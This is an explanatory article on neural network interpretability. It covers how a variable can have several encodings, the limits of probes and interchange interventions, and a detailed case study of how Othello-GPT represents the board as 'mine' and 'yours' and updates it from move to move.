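# One variable in several encodings: how neural networks store the same quantity in different formats for different computations

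## Variables, encodings and the parts of a network that read them

A neural network turns an input into an output through long lists of numbers. Interpretability research studies how such networks work inside, largely by finding out what those numbers represent. The same quantity can appear among them in more than one form, each suited to a different use. A network that plays a board game may represent a disc as black or white, or as belonging to the player whose turn it is. A network that adds may store the rough size of a sum in one place and its last digit in another. Similarly, a person may know that a meeting is at three o'clock and also that it is in twenty minutes.

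It is often hard to tell whether a network stores a quantity in two forms or researchers have described one form in two ways. The answer depends on where the network stores the numbers, which later parts use them, and what happens when someone changes them.

### Activations

A network's activations are the numbers it computes on a particular input. Its weights, which stay fixed after training, determine how it computes each set of activations from the one before. The activations at one point in the network form a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the numbers.

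Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds the outputs of its attention heads and its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) back to it. An attention head copies information from the stream at one token position to the stream at another. The MLP applies a nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately.

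The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head often works with only 64 or 128. Two heads can therefore write to parts of the stream that do not overlap. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. A transformer has room to hold one quantity in two places, and it can keep an old encoding after computing a new one.

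A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time. At each step, it updates a single vector, the hidden state, using the previous hidden state and the new item: h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t)). A standard recurrent network cannot look back at earlier items, so the hidden state has to hold anything the network will need later.

### Variables, formats and readers

A variable is a quantity that takes different values on different inputs, such as the owner of a board square or the answer to a sum. An encoding is a pattern in the activations that varies with a variable's value. Its format is the rule that maps values to activations. For example, the value may set the sign along a direction, the length of a vector, or a position on a curve. A reader is a later part of the network, such as an attention head, whose output depends on the encoding. A conversion is a computation inside the network that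 produces one encoding of a variable from another.

*Talking Heads* describes layers in language models that write features into small subspaces of the residual stream, where later layers read them. A subspace here is a set of directions that one can read or edit separately from the rest. One such subspace in GPT-2 has three dimensions.

The format of an encoding does not determine what its readers do with it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows mathematically that even when a feature lies along a single direction, the vector that best recovers it can differ from the vector that carries it. Readers can also respond to the same encoding in opposite ways. In *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, Shu (2026) changed the background texture of images and then weakened the response of one fixed group of 384 units in a vision transformer. Over 264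 images, this increased the background's average effect on one comparison between classes and reduced it on another, though both comparisons came from the same run of the network. The shifts were tiny, between 0.0001 and 0.0002 logits (the unit of the network's raw output scores), but they suggest that the number of readers is not a reliable measure of the number of encodings.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a variable from activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible value and picks the value with the largest sum. It can succeed only where flat boundaries separate the values. A nonlinear probe usually first passes the activations through a layer of units, each of which computes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero (the ReLU function).

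A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the variable, but not that the network uses it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a minimal example. Suppose a label Z is 0 or 1, the network's last internal state equals Z, and its scores for the two possible answers are 0 and Z − 2. The second score is either −2 or −1, so the network always gives the first answer, even though a probe on the state recovers the label without error.

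The probe may also have detected a different variable from the intended one. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a classifier for grammatical category can succeed because the activations encode which word is present. A powerful probe may even compute the variable from other information in the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends simple probes and a control task, in which the same kind of probe is trained on random labels. If it learns those nearly as well, its success on the real variable is weak evidence that the activations encode that variable.

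In trained networks too, the activations from which a probe best decodes a variable are not always the ones that affect the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes accurately recovered the count from the tokens that cover the objects, but replacing those tokens' activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found that, for a probe that separates true from false statements, the components of the activations closest to the probe's direction need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

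A failed probe is also weak evidence. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares such a probe to a child who cannot follow scavenger hunt clues that an adult might be able to follow.

### Interchange interventions

Researchers find out what a reader uses by changing the activations and observing the output. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on a "base" input and a "source" input, replace part of the base activations with the same part of the source activations, and then complete the base run. If that part encodes the variable and the readers use it, the output should match what the network would produce for the base input if the variable had the source's value.

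The difficulty is choosing which part to swap. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network that computes "and" from two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false. The hidden layer rotates this pair of numbers by 20 degrees. The output layer adds the two hidden numbers, subtracts 1.8 and outputs "true" if the result is positive, which is correct for every input.

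With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, carrying over only the value of the first input should change the answer to "true". The base's hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94, and the source's first hidden value is 0.60. Replacing the base's first hidden value with the source's gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer stays "false". The swap fails because each neuron mixes both inputs. Undoing the rotation, swapping the first coordinate and rotating back gives 0.08, so the answer changes to "true".

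Distributed alignment search, introduced by Geiger and colleagues, learns such a rotation automatically. The researcher writes a simple algorithm with named variables and decides how many dimensions each variable may occupy. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation in many small steps until swapping values in those dimensions changes the network's output as swapping the matching variable changes the algorithm's. The network's weights stay frozen, and the dimensions outside the swap keep their base values. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many dimensions a variable needs.

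Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a network that receives two pairs of objects and outputs true if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Swaps along learned directions reached 100% accuracy for the two variables "the left pair matches" and "the right pair matches", compared with at most 73% for swaps of whole neurons.

A perfect score can still mislead about which variable the network holds. Geiger and colleagues studied a version of the language model BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They found a subspace that behaved exactly like an encoding of "this word entails that word" (as "dog" entails "mammal"). But a second rotation split the subspace almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word, so it encoded the two words rather than the relation between them. The same test on the network that compares pairs of objects gave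 results at chance level, so that network seems to encode the relation itself.

An edit that has no effect is also ambiguous. If a network stores a variable in two encodings, erasing one may change nothing because the parts that read the variable can still use the other. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down after a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same moment, when either alone would have burned it down.

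### A worked example

Suppose a variable v is either +1 or −1, and let e₁ and e₂ be perpendicular unit vectors in activation space. A network could store v along e₁, so that the activation vector is x = v·e₁, or along e₂, so that x = v·e₂. It could also store two other signs, a along e₁ and b along e₂, where v = ab. The activation vector is then x = a·e₁ + b·e₂.

| Format | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Edit |
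|---|---|---|---|
| v along e₁ | No errors; all weight on e₁ | No errors | Reversing the e₁ part reverses v; a push along e₂ leaves it alone |
| v along e₂ | No errors; all weight on e₂ | No errors | Reversing the e₂ part reverses v; a push along e₁ leaves it alone |
| v as the product ab | At most 75% correct | No errors | Reversing a reverses v, but also changes a for every reader of a |

In the product format, the four possible activation vectors are the corners of a square, and v is +1 at the corners on one diagonal and −1 at the corners on the other. No straight line separates the two diagonals, and the best line classifies three corners correctly (75% accuracy if all four are equally common). Two ReLU units are enough for a nonlinear probe, because together they can compute |a + b|, which is 2 when a and b have the same sign and 0 when they don't, so v = |a + b| − 1.

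Adding a fixed vector cannot set v to a chosen value here. Adding 2·e₁ turns (−1, +1) into (+1, +1), which changes v from −1 to +1, but it also turns (−1, −1) into (+1, −1), which changes v from +1 to −1. An interchange intervention on the whole plane transfers v, but it also transfers a and b, so it cannot show whether the network uses v itself. It is fair to say either that this network encodes v nonlinearly or that it encodes a and b and the probe multiplies them. A part of the network that reads this plane and responds to the product would favour the first description.

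Now suppose the network stores v along both directions at once. The vector is then v·e₁ + v·e₂ = v·(e₁ + e₂), which lies along a single direction, the diagonal between e₁ and e₂. As long as the copies agree exactly, no probe can distinguish two encodings from one encoding along the diagonal. Whether there are two depends on how other parts of the network read them. Suppose one attention head depends only on e₁ and another only on e₂. Reversing the sign along e₁ alone is then a mismatched edit, meaning one that makes the two encodings hold different values, and each head will respond to the value in its own encoding. If every reader instead takes the sum of the two parts, the same edit cancels the signal, and there is only one encoding.

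### Four situations that look alike

When a variable is reported to have "two formats", the formats sometimes belong to different networks. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trained linear probes to recover each number in a six-number sequence from the final hidden state of recurrent networks. The probes were nearly perfect on plain recurrent networks but less accurate at some positions on GRUs and LSTMs, which have gates that control what the hidden state keeps. This hints that the gated networks store part of the sequence in a less linear format. The result is evidence about which formats training can produce, but each network may use only one.

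In other reports, a network stores a variable in one format at an early layer or time step and in another format later. The natural explanation is that the network converts the variable, and it may hold only the format it needs at each point. In a transformer, though, both formats can be present at a later layer, because the earlier encoding stays in the residual stream unless a later layer removes it. Formats can also change during training. Barez and colleagues note that a probe fitted at one stage of training works less well at another, because the same feature may lie along different directions.

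A network may also hold both encodings at once, in different subspaces of the same activations, with some readers that depend on only one of them.

Finally, what look like two encodings may be one encoding described in two ways. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that a network trained on the board game Othello appears to encode the board nonlinearly if the discs are labelled black and white, but linearly if they are labelled "mine" and "yours". Because the players alternate turns, a disc's colour is the product of two signs, one for whose disc it is and one for whose turn it is, as in the worked example. The choice of coordinates can also make one encoding look like two. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to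 it, would not change the model's behaviour.

A variable clearly has several encodings only when one network holds them at the same time. But writers often count it as another example when different networks encode the variable differently, or when two descriptions fit the same encoding.

Even if a network does have two encodings of the same variable, it remains open whether they count as one representation or two. Yetman proposes that an internal state represents something if it carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. Two encodings could each meet all of these conditions, but they could also be halves of one mechanism, which the network always updates together and every reader combines.

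## The Othello board as "mine and yours" or as "black and white"

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. It starts with two black and two white discs on the four centre squares, and black moves first. A player places a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. Those discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times during a game, and a move at one edge of the board can flip discs near the opposite edge. A player with no legal move misses a turn.

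Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves. It has 8 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and a residual stream of 512 dimensions, and it has 25.3 million parameters according to *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026). Each of its 60 tokens stands for a square on which a player can place a disc. The main version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. It never received the rules, the board or the colours of the discs, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers left out every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

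A move in Othello is legal only if it traps an opponent's disc, so to predict legal moves, the network must represent which squares are occupied and which player owns each disc. It does not need the colours, because if every disc changed colour and the turn passed to the other player, the legal moves would stay the same. A relative encoding, which states a value with respect to something that changes, is therefore enough. Here, it would record whether each disc belongs to the player to move. An absolute encoding, which states the value in a fixed frame such as black or white, would also work, but only in combination with whose turn it is.

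### Probes with two sets of labels

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Their best linear probe had an error rate of 20.4%, not much better than the 26.7% achieved on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer of ReLU units had error rates as low as 1.7% on the trained network, but never below 25% on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represents the board, and that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

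Nanda and colleagues probed the same network but changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty". Black discs counted as "mine" at odd-numbered moves, when black is to play, and as "yours" at even-numbered moves. Linear probes classified squares almost perfectly with these labels. The table shows the percentage of squares that each kind of probe classified correctly at successive points in the residual stream.

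| Point | Linear, black/white/empty | Nonlinear, black/white/empty | Linear, mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

The columns may not count layers from the same starting point. At point 0, the black/white probes score about as well as always choosing a square's most common state at that stage of the game (61.8%), as expected before any attention head has brought in information about earlier moves. A score of 90.9% requires that information. But shifting a column by one row would not change the pattern.

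The result settled a disagreement. According to Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing on top of a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both studies, had expected the representation itself to be nonlinear.

### Colour as a product

Let s be +1 if the disc on a given square is black and −1 if it is white. Let t be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. Then m = s·t is +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Since t² = 1, we also have s = m·t.

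Suppose the network stores m along one direction and t along another. The colour s is then their product, like the variable v in the previous section's worked example. A linear probe can compute only a weighted sum, αm + βt + γ. At odd moves a large m means black, and at even moves it means white, so no single α works for both. The turn t alone doesn't help either, because the board has discs of both colours whoever is to move.

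In the worked example, the best straight line got three of the four combinations right, but a probe trained in the usual way would not find it. Training minimises a loss that heavily penalises confident mistakes. For two classes, this loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the weighted sum multiplied by the correct sign, s. If the four combinations of m and t are equally common, z averages zero whatever the weights are, because s·m = t, s·t = m and s all average zero. The loss curve bends upwards, so the average loss is at least its value at z = 0, which is log 2, the loss from giving both classes equal probability. The probe reaches this minimum by setting all three weights to zero.

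A small nonlinear probe can compute the product, as in the worked example. Nanda suggests that the nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues did something like this, combining "I am playing white" with "this square has my colour". We would therefore expect those probes to succeed if the network stores only ownership and the turn. They did slightly worse on colour than linear probes did on ownership (98.7% against 99.6%), which makes sense if they also had to learn the product.

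The network has to work out t. Because t usually alternates from one move to the next, the network can usually infer it from the position in the sequence, but a missed turn breaks the alternation, and the input does not mark missed turns. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that the network still predicted a legal move 98.67% of the time after a missed turn, compared with 99.94% overall, so it can apparently detect most missed turns from the moves.

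### Why the failed probe still scores 75%

A linear probe that has to guess the colour of every disc can still identify the empty squares. After k moves, 60 − k squares are empty, which averages to 30 of the 64 squares, or 46.9%, over the first 59 moves. This is close to the 47.05% in Li and colleagues' data, where always answering "empty" was wrong 52.95% of the time.

Emptiness is easy to read linearly, since a square outside the centre is empty exactly when its token has not yet appeared. A linear probe by Nanda and colleagues told empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy right after the first layer's attention heads. A probe that identified every empty square and tossed a coin for the colour of each disc would score

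46.9% + ½ × 53.1% = 73.4%.

The remaining point or two may come from a small imbalance in the game. A player who has just moved has gained discs, so that player's colour is a little more common. For example, Black's first move always leaves four black discs and one white. A linear probe can use whose turn it is to guess the more common colour.

Li and colleagues' best linear probe scored higher, at 79.6%, which would require the right colour for a little over 60% of discs. A probe could reach even that score without the network encoding colour linearly. Garg compared probes with a "floor", the accuracy a classifier can reach from simple facts about the input, without the network's activations. One such classifier received a record of who had placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but nothing about flips. It got the colour right on 64% of occupied squares and scored 80% overall, while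 Garg's own linear black/white probe on the network scored 74%. With the labels "mine" and "yours", the floor was 81% and the linear probe reached 99%. Only the "mine" and "yours" score is therefore evidence that the network encodes the effect of flips linearly.

The product also predicts that a linear probe can read the colours if it sees only odd moves, where t is always +1 and so s = m. At even moves s = −m, so the same direction should work with its sign reversed, and a probe trained on all moves has to fit two opposite rules. Nanda trained separate black/white probes on odd and even moves, and each was nearly perfect. Their directions were almost exact opposites. The probe trained on odd moves also worked fairly well on even moves once its answers were swapped, though less well in the corners of the board.

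### Edits

Both groups also changed the encoding to check that later layers use it. Li and colleagues chose a new state for one square and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until their nonlinear probe's output matched the new board. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the residual stream at each layer.

In 1,000 test cases, Nanda and colleagues compared the network's top N predictions with the N moves that would be legal on the edited board, counting as errors any illegal moves included and any legal moves left out. When the edit changed a disc's owner, the average number of errors was 0.10 with the linear method and 0.12 with the nonlinear one, compared with 2.72 without any edit. When the edit removed a disc, the averages were 0.02 with the linear method and 0.11 with the nonlinear one, compared with 2.73 without any edit.

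The nonlinear edit does not suggest a second, nonlinear encoding of colour. If s = m·t, the gradient of s with respect to m is t. A gradient step that makes a disc "more black" therefore increases m when black is to move and decreases it when white is. The linear edit makes the same change directly. The gradient step might also change t, but changing t alone would not affect m or the legal moves. Since the predictions did change, the edit must have altered something that works like m.

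Edits based on the linear black/white probes of Li and colleagues left more errors than making no edit. This suggests that those probes had not found a direction that later layers read as colour.

The edits also worked on a set of positions that no legal game could produce. Using their nonlinear probe, Li and colleagues reduced the average number of errors on these positions from 1.76 to 0.18. The later layers evidently compute legal moves from the encoded board rather than just matching move sequences from training.

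### Chess

The evidence for a similar pattern in chess-playing language models is weaker than it looks. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), linear probes with the labels "mine" and "yours" classified 99.6% of squares correctly. But the study trained one set of probes on white's moves and another on black's. Within each set, "mine" always means the same colour, so probes with the labels "black" and "white" would have been just as accurate.

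Comparing the two sets of labels is informative only when the data includes moves by both players. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that linear probes on chess models succeeded with "mine" and "yours" and failed with "white" and "black". Its own measurements don't add evidence for this, because they all come from the full stops in the game notation, where it is always white's turn and the two sets of labels coincide.

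A relative encoding does not seem to be inevitable in networks that play both sides of a game. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) trained linear probes with absolute labels on the final layer of chess models, at the ends of moves by either player. These probes were about as accurate as the earlier relative probes, and sometimes more accurate, possibly because chess pieces never change colour, so an absolute encoding needs less updating than in Othello. Some runs also trained the probes together with the language model, which could lead the model to store the board in the format that the probes read.

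### Is there a second encoding?

Othello-GPT clearly encodes ownership linearly. It might have a second encoding of the board, either in absolute colours or again as "mine" and "yours".

In an appendix to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the model encodes each square's state more than once. For each square, they trained a linear mine/yours/empty probe on the residual stream at the end of layer 5, using 50,000 games. The probe was 99.4% accurate on 10,000 other games. Two directions are enough to separate three states, so they set the activations to zero along the probe's two directions and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe was 33% accurate, which they took as confirmation that the encoding is unique.

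The 33% figure is puzzling because a probe could score about 47% on ordinary positions by always predicting "empty". Either the test gave the three states equal weight or something went wrong when the researchers trained the second probe.

Even if the result is right, the test can detect only some kinds of second encoding. It used linear probes at a single layer, so it could miss a nonlinear encoding or one at another layer. It would also miss a linear encoding of colour. If the network stored s along a separate direction, that direction would survive the removal, but the new probe would have to multiply s by t to recover ownership, which a linear probe cannot do. But the earlier linear black/white probe would have found such an encoding, and it did little better than guessing.

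The test could also miss two exact copies of ownership. As in the worked example, copies that always agree lie along a single diagonal, and a probe will normally point along it. Removing that diagonal deletes both copies, so the new probe can't recover ownership, even if different attention heads read different copies.

Nanda and colleagues had to edit multiple layers to change the network's predictions. This might seem to be evidence against a single encoding of the board, since one might then expect a single edit to be enough. Li and colleagues edited every layer from a chosen starting point onwards because of the same difficulty. In one of their examples, they flipped a disc after the fifth layer, and the next layer partly reversed the change. The reversal stopped only after they repeated the edit at later layers.

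This could happen without a second format. Attention heads in later layers can still read the streams at earlier moves, which the edit did not touch. Later layers may also recompute the owner of a disc from the moves and write it to the same directions again. Nanda and colleagues similarly suggest that later layers use leftover information from earlier ones, or that the network repairs itself after an edit. They also found that the probes at different layers point in similar directions, as one would expect if successive layers refine a single encoding. Training may have added to the redundancy. Nanda notes that it included dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero and so favours networks that don't depend on any one of them.

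Editing one layer is sometimes enough. In a handful of case studies, Nanda reversed the ownership coordinate at a single layer, which often produced the intended change, though some cases needed a larger edit or an earlier layer. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) likewise found that edits at certain layers affect the predicted move, with the strongest signs of use about halfway through the network. The need for repeated edits is therefore evidence that the network computes the board more than once, but not that it stores the board in more than one format. A mismatched edit could provide better evidence, but it requires a candidate for the second encoding, and these experiments do not identify one.

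### Shared factors behind 192 directions

The linear probe uses 192 directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. It does not link directions that share a state, such as "mine on A1" and "mine on A2", or a square, such as "mine on A1" and "yours on A1". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) looked for the parts these directions share in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*.

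Their probe learns a vector r for each square, a vector f for each state, and a linear map that turns the activations into a matrix B. The score for a given state on a given square is rᵀBf, and the probe picks the state with the highest score. Once training has fixed r, f and the map, the score is still a weighted sum of the activations, but the probe has to build all 192 sets of weights from the same vectors and map.

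This probe uses 52 numbers for each square and two for each state. It reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary linear probe. One of the two state dimensions separates empty from occupied squares, and the other separates the current player's discs from the opponent's. Edits based on the new probe reduced errors to nearly zero, even when they changed several squares at once.

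To test whether overlap between directions could alone explain the new probe's small size, Lee and colleagues compressed the ordinary probe using singular value decomposition, a standard method that takes no account of squares or states. With about as many parameters as the new probe, the compressed version reached only 85%, and it needed about 50% more to reach 99%.

The vectors for the squares also reflect the layout of the board, which the network never received. About 60% of the vectors closest to a given square's vector belong to its neighbours on the board. The row and column distances between squares explain 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors are. For a probe trained on artificial activations, in which each combination of square and state had its own random vector, these distances explain only 24%. The probe's design and the distribution of Othello positions therefore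 explain some, but not all, of the pattern.

The ordinary and factored probes describe the same encoding at two levels of detail. When each square has 64 numbers instead of 52, the factored probe can reproduce the ordinary one, and the two sets of directions match almost perfectly. They still match closely with fewer numbers. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself uses separate parts for squares and states. Showing that it does would require finding a later layer that reads one part without the other.

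### What counts as linear

Nanda and colleagues compare the choice of labels to a choice between distance and squared distance. A network that computes the gravitational force between two objects might have a neuron that represents the square of the distance between them, since the force depends on that square. The neuron would encode squared distance linearly and distance nonlinearly. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

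Coded as +1 or −1, each of colour, ownership and turn is the product of the other two, so any two determine the third. Which ones a network stores as directions still affects which probes and interventions work. If a network stored colour and turn as directions and left ownership as their product, linear probes would find black and white but fail on "mine" and "yours", and adding a fixed "mine" direction would not reliably change a disc's owner. Othello-GPT shows the reverse pattern. Some of its attention heads also attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, so ownership seems to be the variable its components use.

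## How the Othello model carries the board from one move to the next

Othello-GPT has a separate residual stream for each move of a game, and each stream encodes the board from the point of view of the player who moves next. The label "mine" therefore refers to white's discs after black moves and to black's discs after white moves, so an attention head that copies a disc's owner from the previous move usually has to reverse the label.

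Only the discs that change colour keep their label from one move to the next. When black flips a white disc, the disc is "yours" before the move, when it is a white disc on black's turn, and still "yours" afterwards, when it is a black disc on white's turn. A newly placed disc is also "yours", because it belongs to the player who has just moved. This probably explains why the probes in *othello gpt 0* (2025), which studied a network for a 6 × 6 board, were about 5% more accurate on the opponent's discs than on the current player's.

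For a given square, let m be +1 for "mine", −1 for "yours" and 0 for empty. Let f be 1 if the latest move flips the disc there, let p be 1 if it places a disc there, and let both be 0 otherwise. As long as the turns alternate,

m(new) = −m(old) − 2f − p.

The −2f term works because a player can flip only the opponent's discs, for which m(old) = −1. The formula contains no products, so a network that already had the old board, the flips and the new disc could compute the new board by addition.

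### One square over three moves

Suppose black opens at D3, white replies at C3 and black plays B3. The table follows the disc on D4.

| After | Colour of D4 | Player to move | Label of D4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | White | Black | Yours |
| Move 1: black D3 | Black | White | Yours |
| Move 2: white C3 | White | Black | Yours |
| Move 3: black B3 | White | White | Mine |

Moves 1 and 2 both flip D4, so its colour changes twice while its label stays the same. Move 3 doesn't flip D4, so its label changes.

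The network cannot update the board one move at a time for a whole game, as a person would. An attention head can read from earlier moves only what earlier layers have written there, so each update takes at least one layer. The network has eight layers, and Nanda and colleagues point out that a game can last 60 moves. The network must instead work on the board at every move in parallel and combine partly computed boards.

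### Alternating heads

An attention head can combine boards from several earlier moves, but it multiplies everything it reads by the same fixed matrix, so it cannot keep the "mine" and "yours" labels from some moves and reverse them from others. If a head gave equal weight to the two previous moves, a disc that had kept its colour would be "mine" in one and "yours" in the other, and the two copies would cancel.

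Othello-GPT avoids this problem because many of its heads attend only to every other move. Some attend to moves an even number of steps back, when the same player was next to move, so they can copy the labels unchanged. Others attend to moves an odd number of steps back and must reverse the labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* found that these two types make up about 62% of the heads in the first layer, nearly all of them in the third and fourth, and less than 27% in the last two. Both types also appeared in a one-layer network.

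*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) traced the copying in a smaller network with six layers. The researchers split its activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and calculated how much each contributed to later ones. In one game, they examined a feature that the third layer's attention wrote at move 8. One head copied the ownership label of a square from move 6 unchanged. Another copied the labels of three squares from move 7 and reversed them. In each case, that head supplied slightly more than 100% of the layer's contribution, and the other heads supplied almost nothing.

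This example clearly shows the sign change, but it comes from a single position. The contributions that He and colleagues traced also account for only a small part of the feature's activation, and most of the rest comes from features with similar meanings.

To attend to the right moves, a head needs information about which player made them. He et al. found that one such head relies on the position in the sequence and on features that indicate whether black or white made the move. The network may therefore use an absolute encoding for the colour of the player who has just moved. But black makes the odd-numbered moves unless a player misses a turn, so these features could instead just distinguish odd from even moves.

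The heads' attention patterns hardly vary between games, which suggests that the heads mostly count steps. A head that counts steps will copy labels with the wrong sign across a missed turn. This may partly explain why Garg found illegal predictions more than 20 times as often after missed turns as overall, though such predictions were still rare.

### The previous colour circuit

A label copied with the right sign can still be wrong if it is out of date. At move 3 in the example above, a head that reads move 2 correctly reverses "yours" to "mine". A head that reads move 1 keeps "yours", which is wrong because move 2 flipped D4. The network therefore has to give more weight to move 2.

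The "previous colour circuit" is a proposed account of how the Othello model carries the board from one move to the next. In this account, the attention heads take a weighted average of a disc's earlier labels, with the signs corrected. Nearby moves and moves that flipped the disc get more weight. The result is roughly the disc's colour after its last flip, so the MLP only has to add the new disc and the new flips.

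In one game, attention in the second layer changed D3 from "yours" to "mine", possibly because a move three steps earlier had flipped it. The MLP in the same layer then detected that the latest move had flipped D3 back, and changed it to "yours".

A test over 64,000 games reduced the residual stream to the directions for "mine", "yours", "flipped" and the average activation. A probe then read the owner of each occupied square from what the attention layers would write given only these directions. This reading matched the probe's reading of the real attention output 81.8% of the time overall, and 97% of the time for some combinations of layer, move and square. With the "flipped" direction alone, the overall match was 76.8%.

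These figures measure agreement with the attention layers, not with the true board. If the two owners were equally common, random guesses would agree half the time, so an agreement of 0.818 leaves a good deal unexplained. The author considers the account a rough approximation of something more complicated.

### Encoding which discs have just flipped

The circuit relies on a variable that records which discs the latest move flipped. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to detect these flips. Because a move flips only a few discs, they reported the F1 score, which combines the share of reported flips that are real with the share of real flips that the probe finds. The score rose from 75 at the first point in the residual stream to 97 at the sixth.

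They also subtracted the "flipped" direction for one disc that the latest move had flipped. If later layers use this direction, the network should predict moves as if the disc had not flipped. The average number of errors, measured against the board with that disc unflipped, fell from 1.686 to 0.486.

The edit does not prove that later layers use the flip itself. A disc that has just flipped is always "yours", so a probe for flips may partly pick up the "yours" direction. Subtracting the probe's direction would then also push the disc towards "mine", much like the ownership edits in the previous section.

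Some neurons in early layers compute flips from simple patterns. In the network that He and colleagues studied, the second layer's MLP detected one flip by combining three features for discs played along the same line. Singh and colleagues describe a neuron in Othello-GPT that responds when a player has just moved at A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The neuron responds regardless of who owns the discs on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, but later layers usually correct the errors.

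Such neurons led to the hypothesis that Othello-GPT works out the board with a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that are often but not always right, instead of one general procedure. One experiment is mild evidence against a strict version of this hypothesis, in which each flip depends only on neurons that follow a matching rule. If that were true, the network should still get the flips right when all the other neurons in the layer are fixed at their average activations. In most layers, it did no better than when every neuron was fixed. But the experiment tested only one family of rules, so the network could still be using other local rules.

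### State and change

At any one move, ownership and flipping are different variables. Two games can reach the same board with the same player to move, even though their last moves flipped different discs. The "flipped" direction is therefore not a second format for ownership.

Over a whole game, however, the changes determine the board. If no player misses a turn, a disc is "yours" if it was placed or last flipped an even number of moves ago, and "mine" if that number is odd. The changes recorded at all the earlier moves are therefore a second encoding of the current board, spread over many residual streams. The alternating heads may convert this encoding into ownership at the current move. The agreement of 0.768 from the "flipped" direction alone is consistent with this idea but does not establish it.

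Cao and colleagues confirmed that the ownership encoding follows individual flips. They compared each of 1,000 moves that flipped exactly one disc with another legal move, by the same player in the same position, that did not flip that disc. A probe's score for "mine" minus its score for "yours" differed by an average of 13.98 logits between the two moves. The comparison controls for the reversal of all the other discs' labels, which happens after either move.

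This result does not show where the network gets the new owner from. Changing the "flipped" encoding at an earlier move, while leaving the ownership encoding there alone, could help to find out. If the network's encoding of the current board then changed, that would be evidence that the network uses the earlier "flipped" encoding.

### Neurons that recognise legal moves

Once the network has encoded the board, later neurons can detect patterns that make a move legal. For example, a player can move at C1 if C1 is empty, D2 is "yours" and E3 is "mine". Othello has 1,036 such patterns.

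Singh and colleagues looked for neurons that follow rules of this kind. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the owner of a square, the latest move or the latest flips. In layer 5, the sixth of the eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation (R² above 0.7) for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

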